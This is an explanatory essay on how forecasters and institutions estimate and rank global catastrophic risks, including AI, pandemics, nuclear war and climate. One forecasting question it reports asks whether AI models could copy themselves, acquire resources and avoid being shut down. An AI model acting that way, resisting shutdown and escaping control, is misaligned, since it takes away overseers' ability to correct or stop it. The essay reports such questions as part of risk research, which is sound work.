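Several participants blamed the format. One had about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he or she had forgotten the details. This participant had spent 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Another wanted to set up calls to find the source of disagreements. Karger read the debates as they happened and found their quality very uneven. In some, an expert would cite Ord's estimates, a superforecaster would object that these were only one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion would go no further. He now thinks the tournament had too many questions and too little structure.

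A better format may not be enough to produce agreement, though. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a follow-up project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and mostly came to understand each other's arguments, yet barely converged. The researchers also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow the gap. They expected the best of these to close it by only about one percentage point out of 25.

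One such question shows why. It asked whether an independent evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, their present estimate has to be the average of the two estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If *x* is their estimate when the evaluator finds nothing, then

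0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x*, so *x* ≈ 0.09%

The sceptics therefore had a 99% chance, in their own view, of ending up almost exactly where they started.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group saw a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. These outcomes included extinction, and the loss of at least half the population along with a large fall in well-being. In the tournament, the relative gap between the groups was also smaller for later dates. The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. In a survey after the tournament, participants were asked to suppose that AI able to replace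 human labour arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the experts put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 7%, and the superforecasters put it at 3%.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a psychological explanation. People who weighed the evidence methodically should have learned something from four months of argument, but people also look for evidence that confirms what they already think. They have less reason to resist this habit when they won't face the embarrassment of being proved wrong for decades. In support of this explanation, the paper reports that participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

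That pattern is suggestive, but consistent beliefs could explain part of it. Someone could reasonably expect modest changes over two years and dangerous ones in thirty. As Karger himself notes, an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line at the beginning.

### The 2025 accuracy check

In September 2025 the institute published a check of the first 38 questions with known answers. It counts 172 questions in all, probably because many asked about several dates. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

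Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
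| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But all four resulted from one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. Treated as a single result, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

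The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 32 times as much, and the experts 60 times. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. So although the two groups were equally accurate overall, their accuracy differed by subject.

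Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits such algorithms. Neither algorithm would have helped much in forecasting an unprecedented catastrophe.

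### Whether accuracy went with worry

The institute had hoped that forecasters' short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlations between that accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero and not statistically significant.

This doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for distant events. Karger and his colleagues compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that the two groups made very similar short-run forecasts. Checking those forecasts could therefore provide little evidence about which group was right about 2100.

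Other evidence is also thin. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a review by Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods can also do so over long ones. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. Results like this will test forecasts over eight years, but they won't show how well people can forecast over eighty.

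Forecasters with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the fifth who best predicted other people's answers gave a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. These top groups were tiny, with only five experts and 16 superforecasters.

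It is also unclear what these scores measure. The institute and Hadshar note that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, who form a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts together. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone who believes the risk is 20% will probably guess too high when predicting a group median of 0.38%, and will score badly even if 20% is right.

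### Which group to believe

The case for trusting the superforecasters is that their accuracy has been measured, while many experts have never had their probability estimates checked. The experts may also be unusually worried, since someone who thinks extinction is likely has more reason to study it. The organisers recruited partly through their own professional networks. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about extinction is common in that movement.

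Selection could also have worked in the other direction. Karger suggests that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months on forecasts. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they didn't think the risks were real, so those who did may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. He adds that the experts' figures resemble those in earlier expert surveys, but those surveys could easily have had the same selection problem.

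The nuclear forecasts offer a rough test of whether people become specialists because they are unusually worried about a risk. If they do, nuclear specialists should have given higher estimates than the other experts. Their estimate for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 8%, the same as that of experts from other fields and close to the roughly 7% given by people who study existential risk in general. For extinction, nuclear specialists gave 0.55%, nearly three times the 0.19% given by experts from other fields but below the 0.7% given by people who study existential risk in general. With only 13 nuclear specialists, this is weak evidence, and it can't settle the question for AI, where people most suspect this kind of selection.

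The experts' defenders can also argue that the superforecasters' record on elections and prices is a poor guide to how well they predict a fast-changing technology, and the AI results give this argument some support. A superforecaster could reply that predicting a test score is very different from predicting extinction. Before the results came in, the two groups agreed much more about AI's abilities than about its effects. The experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%.

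Participants who gave high estimates for one hazard also tended to give high estimates for the others. This may reflect general pessimism, a considered belief that civilisation is fragile, or an expectation that AI will increase the danger from weapons and pathogens. Karger doesn't think the data can separate a general bias from a real link between the risks.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't impose costly restrictions based on such numbers, though it doesn't object to forecasting as research. Karger answers that policymakers already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. He suggests testing a decision against both groups' figures and being less confident in it if they lead to different choices.

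Suppose that a programme costing $1 trillion would remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI, in a world of 8 billion people. If the risk is 3%, as the experts estimated, the programme would save 2.4 million expected lives by 2100, at about $420,000 each. If it is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated, the programme would save about 300,000, at about $3.3 million each. A government willing to pay $5 million per life would fund the programme on either estimate, but one willing to pay only $1 million would fund it only if it accepted the experts' estimate.

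The participants disagreed less about spending than about probabilities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both the experts and the superforecasters gave AI the largest share. The two groups differed when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks. The experts still put AI first, but in the survey after the tournament the superforecasters gave more to nuclear weapons than to AI.

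## Putting risks in order

Two people who agree on every probability can still rank the same risks differently. One may rank them by how many people each is likely to kill, and the other by how many lives an extra million dollars spent on each would save. Ranking methods differ in which criteria they use, so the choice of method can matter as much as the estimates.

### The risk matrix and Britain's register

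A risk matrix is a grid that sorts risks into cells by bands of likelihood and impact. Each cell has a colour or priority level, so placing a risk in a cell also ranks it. Hospitals, oil companies and governments use matrices because they are quick and don't need exact numbers.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It covers 95 risks, including floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks. For each one, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes.

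Officials then give the scenario two scores. The likelihood score depends on the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the assessment period, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* page from the 2023 edition. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment.

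| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. Two risks with the same annual probability can therefore get different scores. At 2% a year, a flood has a 9.6% chance of happening within five years and scores 4, while a cyberattack has a 4% chance of happening within two years and scores 3.

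The scales also cover too narrow a range for global catastrophes. The 2026 edition gives the highest impact score to a pandemic in which an unknown pathogen makes up to half the population ill. It gives the same score to a failure of the water supply, and a war that killed everyone in Britain couldn't score higher. A one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-a-thousand chance both get the lowest likelihood score.

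### What the register leaves out

When officials exclude extreme scenarios, they leave out much of what researchers on global catastrophic risk study, and perhaps most of the expected deaths if the distribution is heavy-tailed. Even a less extreme event can kill more people than the official scenario. In the 2017 register, officials suggested that an emerging infectious disease might kill up to 100 people in Britain, although they expected far more deaths from pandemic influenza. COVID-19 later killed more than 200,000 people there.

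New hazards may have trouble getting onto the register. Internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) lists insufficient evidence to assess a risk among the problems with proposed risks. If departments drop risks for that reason, they will tend to drop the ones nobody has studied.

The UK government assesses slow-moving "chronic" risks separately. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the effects of AI. It uses a different method, so readers can't tell whether officials rank AI above or below a pandemic. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the science department's separate AI risk register already included such scenarios.

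Some omissions are meant to keep information secret. The Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories*, from the 2023 edition, describes a missile attack but omits its place on the matrix, and mentions a separate scenario for a nuclear attack. The scoring also focuses on harm inside Britain, even when the event happens elsewhere, according to the same edition's *Risk assessment methodology*. If that rule still applies, a famine that killed a hundred million people abroad would be scored mainly on its effects in Britain.

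These limits matter less for emergency planning, the register's main purpose. The government doesn't need an exact ranking to prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. But the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) found that British plans still deal with one emergency at a time, rather than several that happen together or trigger one another.

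### Why a matrix can rank risks wrongly

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can give the larger of two risks the lower priority. For example, a matrix might divide likelihoods at 1% a year and put all risks of one to ten million deaths in the same impact band. It would then rank a 0.9% annual chance of killing 9 million people below a 1.1% annual chance of killing 1.1 million, although the first risk's expected toll is 81,000 deaths a year, nearly seven times the second's 12,100.

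Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. The results are worst when severe events are rare and mild ones common. Take a simple matrix that scores frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each scale at 0.5. A hazard is "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is. Now suppose that every hazard lies on the line

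frequency = 0.75 − severity

A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35, so its risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14, and the matrix rates it low. A hazard with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15 and a risk of 0.09, but the matrix rates it medium. Every "medium" hazard on this line is a smaller risk than every "low" one, so the matrix gets all of these comparisons wrong, whereas random guessing would get half of them right on average.

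In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested this criticism on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were rarer, as Cox's argument requires. The "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix put none of the 12 in the wrong order. Errors appeared only when the researchers added artificial data points. They advise using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them.

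That advice is reasonable for a blood bank, but the problem is likely to be worse for global catastrophes, because the deadliest events are usually the rarest and the impact scale often stops before it reaches them. Many organisations worsen the problem by multiplying the likelihood and impact scores. If each step on both scales means a fivefold increase, a risk that scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact has the same expected harm as one that scores 3 for both. Multiplying the scores gives 5 and 9, which ranks the rare disaster lower, while adding them gives 6 for both risks.

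People's scoring habits can have a similar effect. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Risk management*, which reviewed 30 oil-industry papers that recommend matrices, lists centring bias, the tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, among the known faults. A global catastrophe belongs at the ends of both the likelihood and impact scales. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people recommend matrices especially when data are scarce. But if estimates for a hazard run from 0.1% to 3% over five years, it could belong in any of three British likelihood bands.

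### Surveys of what leaders fear

Researchers can also rank risks without calculation, by using a perception survey to ask people which risks they consider most serious. The best-known survey of this kind is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*. More than 1,300 people from universities, business, governments, international organisations and civil society responded between 12 August and 22 September 2025. All were from the Forum's own network, and they chose from a fixed list of 33 risks.

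In one survey question, the World Economic Forum asked which risk was most likely to trigger a "material global crisis" in 2026. Geoeconomic confrontation came first, but only 18% of respondents chose it. The term means using sanctions, supply chains and similar tools against rival countries. The survey's two main lists rank all 33 risks by severity, one over the next two years and the other over the next ten. Respondents don't give a separate probability, so each has to decide how to rate something terrible but unlikely.

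The two-year and ten-year lists differ sharply. Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026) reports that adverse outcomes of AI rank 30th over two years and fifth over ten. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) reports that extreme weather, biodiversity loss and critical change to earth systems take the top three places on the ten-year list, while most environmental risks moved down the two-year list.

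This is partly because the two-year list follows the news. Geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places to first in the World Economic Forum's two-year ranking after a year of trade disputes. Because ranks are relative, environmental risks can fall without anyone thinking they are less dangerous. The longer period also gives slow processes time to do damage and new technologies time to spread. That probably explains much of AI's rise, although the ranks don't show how much its severity score changed. If many risks had similar average scores, a small increase could move one of them up 25 places.

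The World Economic Forum found that different groups of survey respondents broadly agree on the top short-term risks. But the respondents belong to one network and follow much the same news, so their agreement is weak evidence about the risks themselves. The survey is a better measure of what influential people are paying attention to. This makes it a poor guide to neglected risks, since the top-ranked risks already have those people's attention.

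### Expected loss and the problem of tiny probabilities

Ranking risks by expected loss, or probability times harm, avoids both the bands and the headlines. Benefit-cost analysis goes a step further and ranks the possible responses. If a programme lowers the probability of a loss *L* by Δ*p* and costs *C*, its benefit-cost ratio is

(Δ*p* × *L*) / *C*

A hazard with a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing all 8 billion people causes 8,000 expected deaths a year. A programme that halved the risk for $1 billion a year would save 4,000 expected lives annually, at $250,000 each. American regulators often value a life saved at more than $10 million, so by their standard the programme would be very good value.

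The result also depends on how much weight the analyst gives the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm a century away counts for about a nineteenth of the same harm today. An analyst who counts everyone who might be born, without discounting, gets enormous numbers. In 2013 Bostrom used 10¹⁶ as a conservative estimate of the number of future human lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

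Critics object to letting such a small change in probability outweigh almost everything else. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomical benefit in return. However unlikely the victim thinks the stranger is to deliver, a large enough promise gives handing over the wallet the higher expected value. An analyst who follows expected value strictly can be persuaded to favor any option by someone who claims a large enough benefit for it.

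The defenders' best argument proceeds in small steps. Most people would accept a 1% relative cut in their chance of saving some lives if success would save ten times as many. After about 2,060 such trades, they would have exchanged the certainty of saving some lives for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving an unimaginable number. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say which trade was the mistake, and no trade looks worse than the one before it.

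Some philosophers answer that people should ignore probabilities below a threshold, but this makes the ranking depend on how the assessor divides up the risks. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, an assessor would ignore a thousand separate hazards that each have a 1 in 1 million chance of causing a disaster, although together they have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one.

The dispute matters less for the largest risks than for a single grant or research project. In the 2022 tournament, even the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, which is far above any sensible threshold. A single grant or project might change that figure by one part in a billion.

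A risk may also rank first because its estimate is too high. If ten risks are equal, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, at least one risk will almost certainly be overestimated tenfold and come first. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and it is worst where there is the least evidence.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

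The largest risk isn't always the best place to put extra money. Effective altruists often compare problems by three factors: how much good a full solution would do (importance), how far extra effort would go towards solving the problem (tractability) and how few resources it already has (neglectedness). In the most precise version, the three multiply to the good done per extra dollar:

(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

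The middle terms cancel. For example, if solving the whole problem would save a million expected lives, each percentage point is worth 10,000 lives. If a 1% increase in resources solves 0.01% of the problem, it saves 100 lives. When current spending is $100 million, that increase costs $1 million, or $10,000 per life. If current spending were $10 billion instead, it would cost $1 million per life.

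This comparison assumes that a given percentage increase in spending solves the same share of the problem at any budget, so each extra dollar does less than the one before. This is often plausible, because people tend to do the cheapest and most useful work first. The assumption fails when a project needs a minimum amount of money. If a vaccine factory costs $1 billion, the first $10 million may achieve nothing, however neglected the problem is.

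The main objection is that others may have neglected a problem for good reason, having looked at it and concluded that it was hopeless or not real. If ten of 100 proposed risks are real, and funders ignore 95% of the false ones and 30% of the real ones, they ignore about 86 false risks and three real ones. A neglected risk then has a 3.4% chance of being real, compared with 10% for the whole list.

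So neglect should lower an assessor's estimate of a problem's importance, here by a factor of about three. A problem with a hundredth of the usual funding could easily still deserve priority after that reduction. How much to lower the estimate depends on why the problem is neglected. The Biological Weapons Convention has such a small budget because each country would rather leave the cost to others, not because governments doubt that biological weapons are a real threat.

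Spending is also hard to count. Hospitals and disease surveillance help in a pandemic even if their funding isn't labeled as pandemic protection, so an assessor who counts only money with that label will overstate how neglected the risk is.

### Ranking by deliberation

All these methods leave someone to decide what counts as harm. Deliberative ranking gives that decision to a group of citizens or officials, who compare risks on several attributes. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Keith Florig and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known procedure, which has five steps:

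1. Researchers define the risks and sort them into categories.
2. They choose the attributes that matter, such as expected deaths, the largest possible toll from one event, scientific uncertainty and how far people can control their own exposure.
3. They describe every risk on a summary sheet with the same layout.
4. Participants rank the risks alone, discuss them in a group, agree on a group ranking and then revise their own.
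5. The researchers report the rankings together with the reasons and remaining disagreements.

Participants rank the risks directly and also say how much weight each attribute deserves. The researchers use those weights to calculate a second ranking. A participant who says that uncertainty matters most but ranks the best-understood risk first can see the conflict and reconsider.

Morgan and his colleagues tested the procedure in 2001 with 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks at a fictional middle school. The two kinds of ranking agreed fairly well. Groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. Participants were mostly satisfied with the results.

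Global catastrophes would be harder to rank this way. Schools have records of bus crashes and sports injuries, but a summary sheet on engineered pathogens would have to use the same disputed estimates as every other method. Participants can weigh a death toll against a loss of freedom better than a formula can, but they can't tell whether the death toll on the sheet is ten times too high. The group also can't include people from future generations.

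### Three risks in four orders

Three invented risks show how much the method can matter. The figures cover the next five years.

| | Heatwave | Crop blight | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1.5 million | 10 million | 800 million |
| Current spending | $2 billion | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Share of problem solved by 1% more spending | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

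For the matrix, an assessor scores likelihood using the British bands, gives an impact score of 5 to anything that kills more than a million people, and multiplies the two scores. For the deliberation, a panel scores each risk from 0 to 10 on three attributes: expected deaths (weighted 40%), the largest possible toll (30%) and how little people can do to protect themselves (30%). The panel gives the pathogen 10, 10 and 6, the heatwave 3, 2 and 10, and the blight 5, 5 and 2.

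| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix | Heatwave (25) | Blight (20) | Pathogen (10) |
| Expected deaths | Pathogen (4 million) | Blight (1 million) | Heatwave (450,000) |
| Cost of saving one more life | Blight ($10,000) | Heatwave ($222,000) | Pathogen ($500,000) |
| Deliberation | Pathogen (8.8) | Heatwave (4.8) | Blight (4.1) |

The four methods rank the risks in four different orders, and changes to the inputs would produce others. If the panel changed its weights to 50%, 40% and 10%, the blight would move above the heatwave. If the world spent $100 million on the pathogen instead of $10 billion, saving one more life from it would cost $5,000, and the pathogen would move from last place to first on that measure.

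## Why large assessments produce different lists

The three invented risks changed rank only because the ranking method changed. Real assessments also start from different lists of risks. RAND's study for the US government, the Global Challenges Foundation's latest report and the Lancet Commission's findings on threats to health all came out between October 2024 and October 2026. Only nuclear war, climate change and AI appear in all three, and each covers a different set of AI risks. The foundation looks at AI in military decisions, the commission at malicious use, and RAND at both accidental and intentional harm.

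### RAND's six hazards

Congress largely chose RAND's list by naming the hazards in the 2022 Act. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) narrows the Act's "emerging technologies" to AI and treats synthetic biology as part of the pandemic risk. One to three researchers covered each hazard, searching research databases for unclassified studies and summarising what they found.

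They asked the same questions about every hazard: how it could cause a catastrophe, what the consequences would be, how the risk might change over the next decade, what could reduce it and how good the evidence is. They considered four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capability, such as health or control over one's surroundings. A disaster that killed relatively few people but destroyed governments everywhere could therefore count as a catastrophe. They recorded deaths only by order of magnitude, from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more".

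The table condenses their findings. The last column says whether they list extinction among a hazard's most significant consequences.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade | Extinction listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations | Constant or falling | Yes |
| Supervolcanoes | Largest eruptions about once in 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, less clear what they do globally | Constant | No |
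| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising | Yes |
| Climate change | Below 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising | No |
| Pandemics | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little on accidents or engineered pathogens | Rising | No |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Few data and little rigorous modelling | Rising, but very uncertain | No, but "human disempowerment" is |

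The two natural hazards have the firmest frequency estimates, and they are not getting worse. Willis and colleagues deliberately did not centre the study on probabilities, because the evidence for most of these hazards is thin. They doubt that even a structured elicitation would help much with very new or poorly understood hazards. They also think the hazards arise in such different ways that comparing them by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal". They preferred to describe step by step how each catastrophe could unfold, so that planners can see where to intervene.

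This caution is reasonable for AI, but a government still has to divide its money, and an official without a published probability will probably use a private guess that nobody can criticise. The study also concludes that global catastrophic risk is rising overall, which is hard to establish without some view of how large each risk is. The conclusion is plausible, because a small fall in the asteroid risk could hardly offset a rise in the risk of nuclear war. The study is less consistent on AI, because it describes the uncertainties in one passage as too large to determine the change in risk with any confidence, but lists the risk as increasing in a table.

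Willis and colleagues have high confidence that people can recover from lesser disasters and that extinction would be permanent, but low confidence in anyone's understanding of how a catastrophe would lead to extinction. They add that low confidence doesn't mean low probability. So when they write that nuclear war could result in extinction, they aren't estimating how likely that is.

The study sorts the six hazards by how far the damage would spread and how good the evidence is, rather than ranking them, and matches each group to a way of managing it. For regional events that scientists understand well, such as small asteroid impacts and stronger hurricanes, existing emergency plans are a good start. Global and poorly understood threats need research, new institutions and strategies that would work tolerably in many scenarios. Poor evidence therefore leads to more research, which is an advantage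 over a register that drops a risk for lack of evidence.

Willis and colleagues also looked for countermeasures at four stages: making the event less likely, interrupting it, limiting the damage and recovering afterwards. They found no credible way to prevent a supereruption. For AI, they marked recovery as "not applicable" because the possible outcomes are too uncertain to plan for. After the assessment, the Act requires a strategy to protect civilians and a national exercise to test it.

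Willis and colleagues left out cancer and cardiovascular disease, which separates their study sharply from the Lancet Commission's work. Both diseases would meet one of the study's measures, a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, because cancer kills about 10 million people every year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million. The researchers excluded them because they were interested in new events that might make civilisation collapse, which these diseases have not done. They acknowledge the objection that studying possible catastrophes can draw attention away from harm that is already happening.

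### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

The Lancet Commission included familiar causes of death. It defined threats as "the largest causes of future health loss that are amenable to policy action", according to World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. Its members came mainly from public health. They considered hundreds of possible threats and used a new risk analysis from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation covering 204 countries and territories, according to Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026).

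They needed a unit that could measure the harm from both a war and a chronic illness, so they chose the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which adds the years lost to early death to the years lived in poor health, weighted by severity. Dying 40 years early counts as 40 DALYs, and living for 20 years with a condition that takes away a tenth of full health counts as two.

For each threat, the researchers modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one from 2025 to 2100. The difference is what they call amenable DALYs:

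amenable DALYs = DALYs lost in the worst future − DALYs lost in the best future

A disease that kills many people would therefore score zero if no policy could reduce it. The table gives six of the totals, from Europa Press and from Dockrill's *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (2026).

| Threat | Amenable DALYs, 2025–2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity, including poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 billion |
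| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear war with famine | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

The other threats are air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, the collapse of international health aid, conventional war, alcohol, high blood pressure, natural pandemics, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing. The totals can't be added together, because if someone has obesity, high blood pressure and a poor education, the same lost years of healthy life may be counted under all three. For comparison, the commission expects all disease and injury to cause 246 billion DALYs over the period.

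The commission ranked threats in two ways. Obesity came first by total DALYs, but in its "threat pyramid" the commission put nuclear war and malicious AI in a separate top tier because they could cause extinction.

The commission had different reasons for leaving out other possible causes of extinction. It judged asteroids and supervolcanoes too unlikely to matter before 2100. RAND's frequencies allow a rough check of this, assuming a world of 10 billion people who would each lose 40 years:

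- A globally devastating asteroid has about a 7.5 in a million chance of arriving within 75 years. Even if it killed everyone, the expected loss would be about 3 million DALYs, far below the commission's threshold of 1 billion.
- A supereruption has about a 0.5% chance of happening within 75 years. It would have to kill about 5 billion people for the expected loss to reach 1 billion DALYs.

By the commission's own measure, leaving out asteroids was clearly reasonable, and leaving out supervolcanoes probably was too. Mirror life is different because nobody has made such organisms, and the commission thought it too early to quantify the danger. A reader can't tell an unknown risk from a negligible one, because the list omits both. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME* reports that the commission wants a rolling annual review, which would give it a chance to add mirror life later.

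The figures on the list may not all measure the same thing. Europa Press describes the nuclear total as accounting for how likely a war is, and the climate total as the health loss avoided by limiting warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C. But Willis and colleagues put the chance of warming above 4°C at less than 1%, though possibly over a shorter period. If the commission counted the whole difference between the two climate scenarios without weighting it by probability, the climate total is not an expected loss like the nuclear total, and ranking them against each other would be a mistake. The World Health Summit calls all the totals "expected", so the commission may have weighted the climate scenarios too.

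Another reason the climate total is probably too low is that it covers only direct harms that researchers can measure now, such as heat and air pollution, and leaves out drought, displacement and effects on mental health. This kind of comparison favors threats with well-studied effects, like obesity.

DALY totals also fall when fewer people are born, because there are fewer people to fall ill. Dockrill reports that better education lowers the projected burden partly by slowing population growth. By the same logic, extinction in 2050 would prevent the ordinary disease of the following 50 years, or about 160 billion DALYs at the commission's average rate. That would not be a benefit, so the commission was right not to rely on DALYs alone for threats that could end humanity.

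Its estimates of the odds of extinction from AI have weaknesses too. Anderson traces them to the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters gave about 0.4% and AI specialists 3%. Those forecasts were four years old when the commission reported, and by then both groups had turned out to have underestimated progress in AI. The forecasts also covered AI in general, and some of the forecasters were presumably thinking of people losing control of AI, which isn't the threat on the commission's list.

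### The Global Challenges Foundation's shorter list

The Global Challenges Foundation has changed its list considerably. In 2015 it published a list by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong of twelve risks that could end civilisation. They were nuclear war, extreme climate change, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes, ecological catastrophe, AI, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, collapse of the global system, bad global governance and risks nobody had yet identified, a category few other lists include.

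The Global Challenges Foundation's later reports rely on invited specialists. For its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020 Annual Report*, the foundation asked experts to explain the risks, as a "catalyst" for global discussion. Its *Global Catastrophic Risk Report 2026*, published in December 2025, covers five risks: climate change, biodiversity loss, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids. Each section has a two-page overview of the risk and how the world governs it, followed by an expert's article on one theme. Fatima Denton and Johan Rockström, co-chairs of a scientific group called the Earth Commission, wrote a piece on the stability of the Earth system.

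This format suits the foundation's aim. According to the Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025), the report calls for stronger global cooperation and governance. Separate experts can explain what is wrong with a particular treaty or institution, but none of them has to compare their risk with the others. The order in which the report lists the risks is therefore weak evidence about which is greatest.

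The shorter list is not evidence that the missing risks have become smaller. Natural pandemics have no section of their own, even though COVID-19 happened between the two lists and pandemics clearly need international cooperation. Asteroids have a section, even though RAND expects that risk to stay constant or fall. The foundation may have kept the list short so that busy people would read the report.

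| | RAND (2024) | Lancet Commission (2026) | Global Challenges Foundation (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess catastrophic risks for the US government under the 2022 Act | Compare threats to health up to 2100 | Encourage debate and global cooperation |
| People | Policy researchers | Public health leaders and health modellers | Invited specialists in each risk |
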